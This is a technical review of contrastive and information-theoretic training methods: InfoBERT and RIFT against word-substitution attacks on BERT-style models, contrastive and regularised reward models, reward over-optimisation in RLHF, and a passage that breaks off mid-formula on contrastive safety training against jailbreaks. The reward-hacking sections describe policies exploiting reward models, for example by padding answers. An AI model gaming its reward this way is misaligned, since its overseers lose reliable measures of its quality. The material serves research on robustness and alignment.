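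Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, started from the information bottleneck, the idea that a representation should keep what it needs to predict the label and discard the rest of the input. An attacker changes individual words, so features that hold less information about the exact words should be harder to manipulate. For a text of n words, the objective is to maximise

I(Y;T) − nβ Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Tᵢ) + α Σⱼ I(Tⱼ;Z)

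Y is the label, Xᵢ is a word and Tᵢ is its vector just after BERT's embedding layer, before any attention. Z is the final hidden state of the first token, which represents the whole text. The last sum runs only over selected words.

Training with cross-entropy already maximises a lower bound on the first term, so this term corresponds to the ordinary classification task. The second term limits the information that each vector keeps about its word. The third term raises the information that the selected words share with the whole-text vector.

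Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between I(Y;T) on clean text and on adversarial text. The bound falls as the word vectors carry less information about the words. A small difference is not enough by itself, because vectors with no information would do equally badly on both kinds of text, so the label term has to keep them useful.

### Why the two regularisers need opposite bounds

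Neither mutual-information term can be computed exactly, so training optimises a bound on each. Increasing mutual information requires a lower bound, because the true value must be at least as high, while reducing it requires an upper bound. Minimising a lower bound such as log N − L would not reliably reduce mutual information, since a worse critic also lowers the bound without reducing the mutual information itself.

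For the third term, Wang and colleagues use InfoNCE. For the second, they use an upper bound that Pengyu Cheng and colleagues published in 2020:

I(X;T) ≤ E_joint[log p(t|x)] − E_shuffled[log p(t|x)]

The first average is over true word-vector pairs, and the second is over shuffled pairs. The proof starts from the mutual information, E_joint[log p(t|x)] − E[log p(t)], where p(t) is the average of p(t|x) over all words. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so replacing log p(t) with the average of log p(t|x) can only increase the result.

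Computing this bound requires a formula for p(t|x). Wang and colleagues assume that each word's vector has Gaussian noise of fixed variance σ² around it. The upper bound then simplifies to

(1/2σ²) × average of ‖t_a − t_b‖²

where t_a and t_b are the vectors of two randomly drawn words. In practice, therefore, the bottleneck pulls word vectors closer together, whereas SimCTG pushes token vectors apart at the last layer.

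The bound assumes noise, but at test time BERT looks up a fixed vector for each word and adds none. Halving every vector cuts the bound to a quarter, yet the true mutual information stays the same as long as different words have different vectors, because each vector still identifies its word exactly. Any gain in robustness from this term is therefore easier to explain by the shorter distances between word vectors, which may make a substitution less disruptive, than by lost information.

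### How InfoBERT selects stable words

InfoBERT ranks the words in a text by how strongly the classification loss responds to a small change in each word's vector, measured by the length of the gradient at that word. The words with the largest gradients are the easiest for an attacker to exploit, and those with the smallest, often punctuation and words such as "the", carry little information about the answer. InfoBERT keeps the words whose gradient lengths fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles for inference tasks, and between the 75th and 95th for question answering.

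In one example, the premise describes two women playing cards beside a pile of poker chips. The selected words include "two", "playing" and "poker", which a reader would need to judge whether the women are playing poker.

Each selected word's vector forms a positive pair with the whole-text vector Z, and the vectors of the rejected words are the negatives. Because these negatives are not sampled at random, the loss does not guarantee a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected words and the text. A critic could score well by recognising punctuation and common words, without using Z.

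### InfoBERT's original results

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary inference data and tested them on ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool such models. InfoBERT raised accuracy from 33.2% to 36.2% for RoBERTa and from 26.5% to 28.7% for BERT. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that perturbs word vectors, reached 34.4% for RoBERTa and 27.4% for BERT. All these scores are close to or below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. When the training data also included adversarial examples, InfoBERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.3%, and adding InfoBERT to FreeLB raised it from 56.2% to 58.3%.

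InfoBERT's two regularisers contributed about equally. In an ablation with BERT on ANLI, accuracy was 26.5% with neither, 27.7% with the bottleneck alone, 28.0% with the stable-word term alone and 29.2% with both. The tables don't show the spread across seeds, so differences of about a point may be noise.

The gains were much larger on examples from TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms. Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler against plain BERT and RoBERTa, then gave the resulting texts to the other models. The table shows accuracy on altered examples from SNLI, an inference dataset.

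| TextFooler's target | Model tested | Ordinary fine-tuning | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | BERT | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Plain BERT | RoBERTa | 56.6 | 59.8 |
| Plain RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 19.4 | 42.5 |
| Plain RoBERTa | BERT | 44.9 | 45.4 |

InfoBERT's gain was 23 to 37 points when the examples targeted the plain version of the same model, but only 0.5 to 3.2 points when they targeted the other model. The MNLI results follow the same pattern. The large gains are therefore mostly due to the test, which put the baseline at a disadvantage by using TextFooler examples tailored to its mistakes. Plain BERT did better on the examples aimed at RoBERTa than RoBERTa did with InfoBERT.

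Clean accuracy hardly changed, rising from 92.6% to 93.3% on SNLI for RoBERTa and falling from 90.8% to 90.5% on the matched half of MNLI. The most convincing result is on adversarial SQuAD, which uses fixed rules to add a distracting sentence to each passage. InfoBERT raised RoBERTa's F1 score there from 72.9 to 78.5, compared with 76.3 for FreeLB, and left the clean score at 93.5.

### What happened when attackers targeted InfoBERT

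None of these tests let an attacker search for weaknesses in InfoBERT itself. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) both ran each attack directly against each defended model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy under the TextFooler attack on news topics (AG News) and film reviews (IMDB and SST-2). The two teams limited the attacker in different ways, so scores are comparable only within a row.

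| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, AG News | 19.1 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Li and colleagues, IMDB | 10.3 | 29.4 | 19.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, AG News | 9.1 | 13.6 | 65.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, IMDB | 0.8 | 38.3 | 32.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SST-2 | 25.3 | 29.5 | 31.5 |

InfoBERT beat ordinary fine-tuning in every row, and its clean accuracy stayed within a point of plain BERT's. Its advantage over FreeLB is much less certain, with one very large win, two small wins and two clear losses. Li and colleagues classify InfoBERT as a form of adversarial training, so its scores may partly reflect training on perturbed examples.

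Other comparisons of InfoBERT are mixed too. *SemRoDe* (2024) reports gains of 14 to 19 points over ordinary training on AG News under four attacks. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), InfoBERT did worse than FreeLB in five of six tests. On SST-2, *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found InfoBERT no more robust on average than ordinary training.

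*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), co-written by InfoBERT's lead author, applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks. People checked most of the altered texts, because about 90% of those generated automatically had changed meaning or become ambiguous. RoBERTa-large averaged 50.2% on this benchmark with ordinary fine-tuning and 46.0% with InfoBERT, even though the researchers tried several settings and reported the best. With InfoBERT, its average on the original, unaltered tasks also fell, from 91.4% to 89.1%.

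FreeLB, an adversarial training method, normally keeps its perturbations very small. When Li and colleagues removed that limit and searched longer for perturbations, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose to 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB, well above InfoBERT's in the same tests.

### A bottleneck at the last layer

Zhang and colleagues argue that InfoBERT's bottleneck is in the wrong place. A word's meaning depends on its context, which the embedding layer can't take into account. They instead compress BERT's final output into a smaller random vector T and use another upper bound:

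I(X;T) ≤ E[ D( p(t|x) ‖ q(t) ) ]

Here q is a Gaussian distribution that stands in for the unknown p(t). The right side exceeds the mutual information by D(p(t)‖q(t)), which is never negative. The training loss is cross-entropy plus β times this bound, with no contrastive term.

This method beat InfoBERT in all 12 combinations of three datasets and four attacks. Under TextFooler, it scored 68.6% on AG News and 52.2% on IMDB, with clean accuracy within 0.3 points of plain BERT's. The change of layer may not fully explain the improvement, because when Wang and colleagues moved their bottleneck from word vectors to the whole-text vector, robustness fell slightly, from 33.9% to 33.8% on ANLI, or from 56.2% to 55.1% with adversarial training data. The two bottlenecks also use different bounds and treat noise differently. Still, the comparison shows that a mutual-information regulariser can improve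 robustness without InfoNCE.

### RIFT and the chain rule

RIFT tries to keep information, whereas a bottleneck discards some of it. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), who introduced RIFT in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, observed that adversarial fine-tuning moves a model's weights steadily away from their pretrained values. They argue that the model forgets general features of language that would have made it more robust.

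Let S be the features from the model during fine-tuning, T the features from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, and Y the label. In both models, the features are the first token's final hidden state. RIFT maximises I(S;Y,T), the information that S carries about the label and the pretrained features together. By definition,

I(S;Y,T) = E[ log ( p(s|y,t) / p(s) ) ]

Multiplying and dividing by p(s|y) inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

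I(S;Y,T) = E[ log ( p(s|y) / p(s) ) ] + E[ log ( p(s|y,t) / p(s|y) ) ] = I(S;Y) + I(S;T|Y)

The chain rule for mutual information splits I(S;Y,T) into two terms. The label term, I(S;Y), measures how well the features predict the class. The conditional term, I(S;T|Y), measures how much else they retain from the pretrained model once the class is known.

Suppose each review praises the acting, praises the plot, criticises the acting or criticises the plot, and all four kinds are equally common. The pretrained features identify the kind (2 bits), while the label records only whether the review is favourable (1 bit). If fine-tuning keeps only the label information, I(S;Y) is 1 bit and I(S;T|Y) is zero. If it keeps everything, both are 1 bit and sum to the correct 2 bits. Adding I(S;Y) to the unconditional I(S;T) would instead give 3 bits, because the label information is counted in both terms.

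### Why the negatives must share a class

Cross-entropy handles the label term. For the conditional term, RIFT draws a batch of N examples that all have the same label y and applies InfoNCE within it:

L_y = −E[ log ( exp f_y(sᵢ,tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f_y(sᵢ,tⱼ) ) ]

The positive pair is the two models' features for one example. The negatives are the frozen model's features for the other examples in the batch. The critic f_y passes both vectors through small class-specific networks, then divides the cosine similarity of the outputs by a temperature of 0.2.

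The earlier proof of the InfoNCE bound applies within each class if the negatives are random examples of that class. This gives I(S;T|Y=y) ≥ log N − L_y, and averaging over the classes gives a lower bound on I(S;T|Y). This bound cannot exceed log N, which is 5 bits for the IMDB batches of 32 and about 6.9 bits for the SNLI batches of 120.

If the negatives came from other classes, the loss would partly measure information that the label term already covers. In the review example, a model that kept only the label could still rule out every candidate of the wrong class, which would lower its loss. When all candidates share the class, such a model can do no better than chance, so its loss is log N and its bound is zero.

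Gunel and colleagues used examples of the same class as positives, whereas RIFT uses them as negatives, which counteracts class collapse. Negatives from mixed classes would also push features apart across the whole space, while classifier training is meant to gather each class in its own region.

For robustness, RIFT computes S from an adversarially altered text but T from the original, because the pretrained model learned from ordinary text. It adds the contrastive loss, with weight α, to the loss of ASCC, an adversarial training method. At each step, ASCC searches for the mixture of synonyms that most changes the model's prediction, then trains the model to give the same prediction for the original and altered texts.

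### RIFT's results

Dong and colleagues tested 1,000 examples per dataset against two attacks, Genetic and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms. The table gives accuracy for base-size models.

| Data and model | Fine-tuning | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | Ordinary | 93.1 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| | Adversarial | 74.6 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| | RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 94.9 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
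| | Adversarial | 80.1 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| | RIFT | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.3 |
| SNLI, BERT | Ordinary | 89.2 | 40.1 | 19.4 |
| | Adversarial | 79.4 | 75.7 | 72.9 |
| | RIFT | 80.5 | 77.5 | 74.3 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 91.3 | 43.4 | 20.4 |
| | Adversarial | 87.1 | 82.6 | 79.9 |
| | RIFT | 87.9 | 83.5 | 81.1 |

Adversarial training accounts for most of RIFT's robustness. RIFT's conditional term raises accuracy under attack by a further 0.9 to 3.2 points across all eight comparisons, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points. It also recovers some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses, although BERT on IMDB remains 15 points below ordinary fine-tuning. The size of BERT's recovery on IMDB is unclear because the paper reports the adversarial baseline as 74.6% in one table and 78.1% in another. Without adversarial training, the conditional term raised RoBERTa's clean accuracy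 on IMDB by only about 0.3 points.

The main ablation supports conditioning on the class. Replacing I(S;T|Y) with I(S;T) lowered accuracy under attack by 0.7 to 2.2 points. On SNLI, the unconditional version did worse than adversarial training alone in three of four comparisons.

Two simpler ways to prevent forgetting helped less than RIFT. One penalises distance from the pretrained weights, and the other, Mixout, randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training. RIFT beat Mixout by 0.5 to 2.9 points. Neither alternative directly compares the two models' features. A plain penalty on the distance between S and T would have shown whether RIFT's negatives are necessary.

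The attacks were not designed to exploit RIFT's extra loss. The defence also had an important advantage because it trained on the same synonym list that the attackers used, while a real attacker could use words outside that list. Li and colleagues measured how much this helps ASCC, the method RIFT builds on. On AG News, ASCC's accuracy under TextFooler was 39.0% with the attacker's list and 28.2% with a different one. This 10.8-point difference is more than three times RIFT's largest gain over adversarial training.

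RIFT also relies on the defender controlling the fine-tuning. *LoX* (2025), which aims to preserve a model's safety training against harmful requests, rules out RIFT when the attacker does the fine-tuning.

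## Contrasting preferred and rejected answers inside reward models

RIFT took its negatives from examples with the same label, so the label alone could not be used to identify the matching pairs. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) made a similar choice for reward models, which score the answers of other language models. Its negatives come from a worse answer to the same question, so the question's topic is of little use in identifying the matching pairs.

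In experiments, the extra contrastive loss made a reward model clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but language models trained against that reward model improved less. There is more direct evidence that a simpler method reduces over-optimisation, the main failure of reward models. This method keeps an ordinary text-generation loss on the same hidden states and uses no contrastive pairs.

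### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and scores how good the answer is. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for this training.

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a trained language model and replace its output matrix with a small head that turns the last token's final hidden state into a score r. The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one preferred and one rejected. The loss is

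L_pref = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the model gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of being better, and the loss is 0.313.

The preference loss L_pref is InfoNCE with two candidates, where the prompt is the anchor and the preferred answer is the positive. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that searching for a mutual-information critic is equivalent to training a reward model. But log 2 − L_pref is not a valid bound on mutual information, because a rejected answer is not a random draw from the distribution of preferred answers.

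The preference loss scores only whole answers. Nath and colleagues wanted hidden states in the middle of an answer to indicate how the answer would turn out, without needing labels for individual steps.

### Pairs of tokens and a sigmoid loss

The contrastive loss acts on the reward model's last layer. For each preferred answer, Nath and colleagues pick a random source token and a later goal token from the same answer. The hidden states of these two tokens form a positive pair. For the negative pair, they pick another source token from the preferred answer and a goal token from anywhere in the rejected answer.

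Suppose the problem is to find the cost of 3 boxes at $4 each. The correct solution has 3 × 4 = 12, and the wrong one has 3 + 4 = 7. A positive pair might be the tokens "3" and "12" from the correct solution, and a negative pair might be "3" from the correct solution and "7" from the wrong one.

The critic is cosine similarity. Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

L_C = −E[ log σ(cos(h_i, h_j)) + log(1 − σ(cos(h_m, h′_n))) ]

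where h_i and h_j are the positive pair, h_m is the negative pair's source and h′_n is its goal in the rejected answer. The paper prints this expression without the leading minus sign, although it adds the term to a loss that training minimises. The total is L_pref + λL_C, with λ = 0.5.

InfoNCE compares the scores of N candidates for one anchor, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. The sigmoid loss treats each pair as a separate match-or-mismatch classification, so the same constant would change the predicted probability for every pair. The sigmoid loss also has no log N ceiling, because it doesn't compare a set of N candidates.

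The ideal critic follows from a short calculation. Let p⁺(x,y) be the probability of drawing a source x and goal y as a positive pair, and p⁻(x,y) the probability of drawing them as a negative pair. That combination contributes −p⁺ log σ(f) − p⁻ log(1 − σ(f)) to the loss, which is lowest when σ(f) = p⁺/(p⁺ + p⁻). Therefore

f*(x,y) = log( p⁺(x,y) / p⁻(x,y) )

If the negatives were shuffled partners, this would be the log ratio whose average is mutual information. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) met this condition in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the paper the loss comes from. They paired the current state and action of a robot or game character with a state it later reached, and used random states from the data as negatives. They proved that the ideal critic then gives the Q-function up to a constant for each goal. The Q-function here is the probability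 of reaching a goal after a given action. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) uses the same sampling.

Nath and colleagues call their cosine similarities Q-values, but the proof behind that name does not hold for the negatives they use. Their ideal critic would compare how likely two hidden states are to come from the same preferred answer with how likely they are to come from a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. That comparison is useful for ranking answers, but it is neither mutual information nor a Q-function.

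### The limits of cosine similarity in a sigmoid

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so without a temperature the sigmoid only returns values between about 0.27 and 0.73, even for obvious matches and mismatches. The loss therefore can't fall below 0.627, compared with 1.386 when all pairs are perpendicular. The critic also can't represent a probability ratio above e (about 2.7) or below 1/e.

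Easy pairs therefore continue to influence training. The gradient with respect to the cosine has magnitude 0.27 for a positive pair with cosine 1 and 0.73 for one with cosine −1. With InfoNCE at a low temperature, almost all of the gradient would come from the hard cases. The loss still penalizes collapse, since identical vectors for all tokens give a loss of 1.627.

Eysenbach and colleagues avoided the limit by using a dot product, which can take any value. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) keeps unit-length vectors but multiplies their similarity by a learned factor, initially 10, and adds a learned bias. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) proves that training these two numbers can bring the loss to zero for a broad class of arrangements of the vectors. Nath and colleagues did not test either change, so it is unclear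 whether the narrow range limited their results or was a useful constraint.

### Evidence for better scoring

For mathematics, Nath and colleagues started from OpenMath-CodeLlama-7B, which solves problems by writing Python. They trained it on 257,584 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to 12,518 training problems from GSM8k and MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. They then scored the original model's solutions to the test problems.

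The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring would give 0.5. The out-of-distribution column shows the average AUROC across five other sets of maths problems. The lower rows show variants of the contrastive loss.

| Training | GSM8k | MATH | Out-of-distribution average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference loss only | 0.805 | 0.618 | 0.797 |
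| With contrastive loss | 0.852 | 0.708 | 0.835 |
| Negative goals from arbitrary answers | 0.801 | 0.626 | 0.767 |
| Goals averaged over the batch | 0.835 | 0.707 | 0.818 |
| Goals from the last tenth of each answer | 0.841 | 0.696 | 0.789 |
| Sources and goals from the last tenth | 0.829 | 0.643 | 0.828 |

The contrastive loss improved AUROC by about 0.05 on GSM8k and 0.09 on MATH. Out of distribution, the gains ranged from 0.013 to 0.080 and averaged about 0.04. The model was also generally better at judging unfinished solutions.

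Each reward model comes from a single training run, and the variants suggest that seed noise could be large. On mawps, an out-of-distribution set, AUROC was 0.819 with the standard sampling, 0.729 when only the goals came from the last tenth, and 0.831 when both tokens did. The much lower score for the goals-only variant is hard to explain. The gain on MATH is more reliable, because every variant that kept the matched rejected answer beat the baseline.

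On Helpful-Harmless, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies in general conversation, the loss raised the accuracy of a Llama 3 8B reward model from 68.2% to 70.5%. With 8,550 test pairs, the 2.3-point gain is too large to be explained by the choice of test examples, but each method was again trained only once.

### Filtering sampled solutions

Nath and colleagues also used the hidden states directly. They averaged the final hidden states of all preferred training answers into one goal vector, then discarded any new solution containing a token whose cosine similarity to that vector was negative. They chose the final answer by a vote among the remaining solutions.

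This experiment used 50 existing solutions per problem. The filter discarded 36% of them on GSM8k and 66% on MATH. Stopping each discarded solution at its first negative token would have saved 26% of the generated tokens on GSM8k and 56% on MATH. The table compares filtering with choosing solutions by reward score.

| Final answer chosen by | GSM8k accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of all 50 solutions | 84.8 | 55.6 |
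| Vote after cosine filtering | 86.0 | 59.6 |
| Vote of the top 25, standard reward model | 85.8 | 56.5 |
| Vote of the top 5, contrastive reward model | 86.2 | 59.7 |
| Top solution, standard reward model | 80.8 | 43.8 |
| Top solution, contrastive reward model | 84.6 | 51.7 |

A vote of all 50 is a weak baseline because it uses no reward model. The filter beats the standard reward model's best vote by only 0.2 points on GSM8k but by 3.1 on MATH. The contrastive model's ordinary scores did as well as its cosine similarities, which is unsurprising because the two correlated at about 0.98 on unfinished solutions. A more complex reward head lowered the correlation to between 0.87 and 0.92.

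The contrastive loss therefore seems to have improved one measure of quality rather than adding a second. These results all concern scoring, since filtering does not change the model that writes the solutions. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses a different method despite its similar name. It scores a reasoning step by how far the step shifts a model's output probabilities towards the right answer and away from wrong ones, rather than with a hidden-state loss.

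### Evidence for better policies

The more important test is whether a policy learns more from the improved scores. Nath and colleagues trained the same CodeLlama model by PPO with each reward model. The table gives the percentage of problems the trained model solved after one and five episodes, where an episode is one pass through the training prompts. The one-episode figures average four runs, and the five-episode figures come from a single longer run.

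| Test | Before PPO | Standard, 1 episode | Contrastive, 1 episode | Standard, 5 episodes | Contrastive, 5 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 75.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| MATH | 43.6 | 43.4 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 46.5 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 74.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| Asdiv | 77.7 | 77.4 | 79.5 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| mawps | 93.5 | 91.6 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
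| svamp | 79.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 81.0 |

After one episode, the contrastive reward model led on all seven tests, by 1.7 points on average when weighted by test size. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap on any test. But the four runs differed only in the starting value model (a helper network in PPO) and the order of the data. All four used the same two reward models, so the intervals don't reflect variation from retraining them.

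Part of the advantage may be faster learning. On GSM8k, MATH, algebra222 and GSM-Hard, the policy trained with the standard reward model for five episodes scored within 0.2 points of the policy trained with the contrastive model for one. With five episodes each, the contrastive model's policy still scored higher on every test, though usually by a smaller margin.

Nath and colleagues also compared PPO with DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. DPO nearly matched contrastive PPO on GSM8k and MATH, but the model did slightly worse on all five out-of-distribution tests than it had before training.

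For general conversation, they steered Llama 3 during generation towards the average hidden state of 20 good answers. GPT-4 judged the results more helpful than those of a fine-tuned model in 54.8% of comparisons. They did not repeat this with a standard reward model's hidden states, so it is unknown how much the contrastive loss contributed.

### Could topic or style identify a positive pair?

The tokens in a positive pair come from the same answer. In a left-to-right model, both hidden states have access to the prompt and the answer up to the earlier token. A model could therefore lower the loss by recognising that two tokens belong to the same answer, without judging whether that answer is good.

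The loss can reach its minimum even if the hidden states have no common direction for quality. If all preferred answers point in one direction and all rejected answers in the opposite direction, every positive pair has cosine 1 and every negative pair has cosine −1, which gives the minimum loss of 0.627. The loss is the same if each problem has its own axis, with its preferred answer at one end and its rejected answer at the other, but then there is no shared direction that would help with a new problem.

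The filtering results support the first arrangement. Filtering with a single goal vector, averaged over training problems, raised the share of correct solutions on MATH test problems from 40% to 52%. This would be unlikely if every problem had an unrelated axis. The preference loss probably helps produce this arrangement, because it trains one reward head for all prompts.

Topic alone does not explain the gains either. When Nath and colleagues took negative goals from arbitrary answers, a change of subject could often reveal the mismatch, yet AUROC fell to about the baseline on GSM8k and MATH and below it out of distribution. This version did worse even though it fits the theory of Eysenbach and colleagues better, since its negatives are closer to the random ones in that theory.

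Style is harder to exclude. Mixtral-8x7B wrote all the maths solutions, so the reward model could not succeed by recognising the author, but wrong solutions may differ from right ones in length or layout. Differences in style may matter more in conversation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on 1,203 pairs of a good answer and one designed to exploit the scoring, and found severe failures in some categories. It traced them to several directions in the hidden states that encode presentation, not only length. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tests its reward models on answers from a second generator to guard against a related problem. Either kind of test would help show what the reward model learns from the contrastive loss.

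### Regularising hidden states without contrast

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, published a simpler method in the same year. They argued that training a new, randomly initialised reward head distorts the features that the language model learned in pretraining. Their remedy is to keep the original output matrix beside the reward head and train both on the same hidden states:

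total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

The text-generation loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and keeps the hidden states useful for writing text, much as joint training did for the embedding models discussed earlier. α is only 0.01, and there are no positive or negative pairs of hidden states.

Yang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. Each cell gives accuracy with the preference loss alone, then with a text-generation loss added. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are out-of-distribution tests.

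| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 72.1 → 73.2 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 71.2 → 73.4 |
| 40,000 | 68.8 → 71.5 | 70.3 → 78.7 | 69.1 → 73.0 |
| 8,000 | 66.1 → 69.0 | 65.1 → 71.9 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The gains were largest on HHH-Alignment. With 8,000 pairs, a model whose pretrained features stayed frozen scored 68.8 on that test, compared with 65.1 for ordinary training, which supports the idea that training had damaged the features. With 400,000 pairs, random pretraining text worked about as well as preferred answers, but with 40,000 it worked less well.

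The regularised model in this table also had a two-layer reward head, while the baseline had a linear one, so the head may explain some of the difference. When both versions had a linear head, regularisation still raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 40,000 pairs from 68.2 to 78.3 on RewardBench, a broad test of reward models.

These figures show that a reward model's generalisation can be improved without contrastive pairs, but not which method is better, because the two teams used different models, data and tests. A direct comparison would require training the same model with the preference loss alone, with each extra loss added separately, and with both added.

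### Tests against over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when a policy finds answers that score highly but are worse. For example, if the reward model has learned that long answers are usually better, the policy may pad everything it writes. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't detect this, because the policy's answers change as it trains.

Yang and colleagues tested for it directly. They used a separate 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label 20,000 pairs, then trained the other reward models on those pairs. Each trained model chose the best of up to 405 answers, and the gold model scored its choices. With Mistral, the regularised model's choices reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the baseline's. During PPO training, gold scores began to fall early with the baselines but kept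 rising with the regularised model. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the regularised Mistral reward model in 73 of 100 comparisons and the baseline in 21.

PPO in this test lacked the standard penalty for drifting from the original policy, and that penalty would probably have helped the baselines. The gold model was also trained on the same preference dataset, so its scores are not fully independent.

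Nath and colleagues' evidence on over-optimisation is much weaker. In their five-episode run, accuracy did not collapse with either the contrastive or the standard reward model, so the experiment can't show that the contrastive loss prevents over-optimisation. The earlier *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) added SimCSE or a related loss to a reward model and reported steadier rewards during PPO. But steady rewards are not evidence of good answers, because a policy that exploits its reward model also scores well.

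Later work has tested related ideas more often than it has compared these two losses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trains its reward model with Yang and colleagues' regulariser, then adds a separate constraint on the policy and treats the two as complementary. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, used contrastive training to refine already trained reward models and found that it delayed reward hacking. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that training a reward model to give an input and its paraphrase similar scores, without using negatives, led to better policy outputs.

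Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a different cause, that preference training makes the lengths of the hidden states vary too much. They penalised the square of the average reward in each batch, which reduced this variation. In a gold-model test, a policy trained against the standard reward model stopped improving in the second half of training, while one trained against the penalised reward model continued to improve. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons from 47.8% to 52.1% but lowered it on easy ones from 88.4% to 85.0%, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. The policy's answers became 39% shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.4% to 9.0%. The main experiments did not include Yang and colleagues' method.

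Some of this work uses mutual information without contrastive pairs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used an information bottleneck, as InfoBERT did, to keep what predicts the preference and discard other details of the input. Answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in the compressed representation, so the researchers could penalise them during policy training.

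Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found that answers with the same preference label already had more similar hidden states in a policy's deeper layers than answers with different labels. They fed the policy's changing hidden states into the reward model and updated its scoring head throughout training. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following general instructions, rose by 5.2 to 8.0 points. These results suggest that hidden states carry useful information about preferences, but they don't test the sigmoid loss or the text-generation loss.

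Better accuracy may not prevent reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on the exploits a policy had discovered. Its test accuracy barely changed (78.6%, against 78.5% before), and hacking continued. Penalties that changed during policy training worked better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that regularisers often stabilise one experimental set-up and then disappear from the next generation of models.

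## Separating harmful from benign representations in safety training

A contrastive loss can train the model that generates text, as well as the reward models from the previous section that score it. Safety training usually teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get past the refusals. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, instead change the hidden states that produce harmful answers, so that the model can't give a useful harmful answer even if it starts to comply.

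With the method, embedding-level attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded on 5% of harmful requests, compared with 29% under circuit breakers, an earlier defence. The model's general ability barely changed. The gain on Mistral 7B was much smaller. The ablation does not show that separating harmful from benign states caused the improvement, and the tests did not cover harmless requests that look harmful.

### Two triplet losses

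The method uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and supplies reference hidden states. The other starts from the same weights and is trained through LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen weights. Both copies process the same prompt-response pairs, each labelled benign or harmful.

For a benign example, let b be the frozen model's hidden state and b′ the trained model's. For a harmful example, call them h and h′. Let c be the average of h′ over the harmful examples in the batch. The two losses, averaged over the batch, are

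L_benign = max{0, d(b′,b) − d(b′,c) + m_b}

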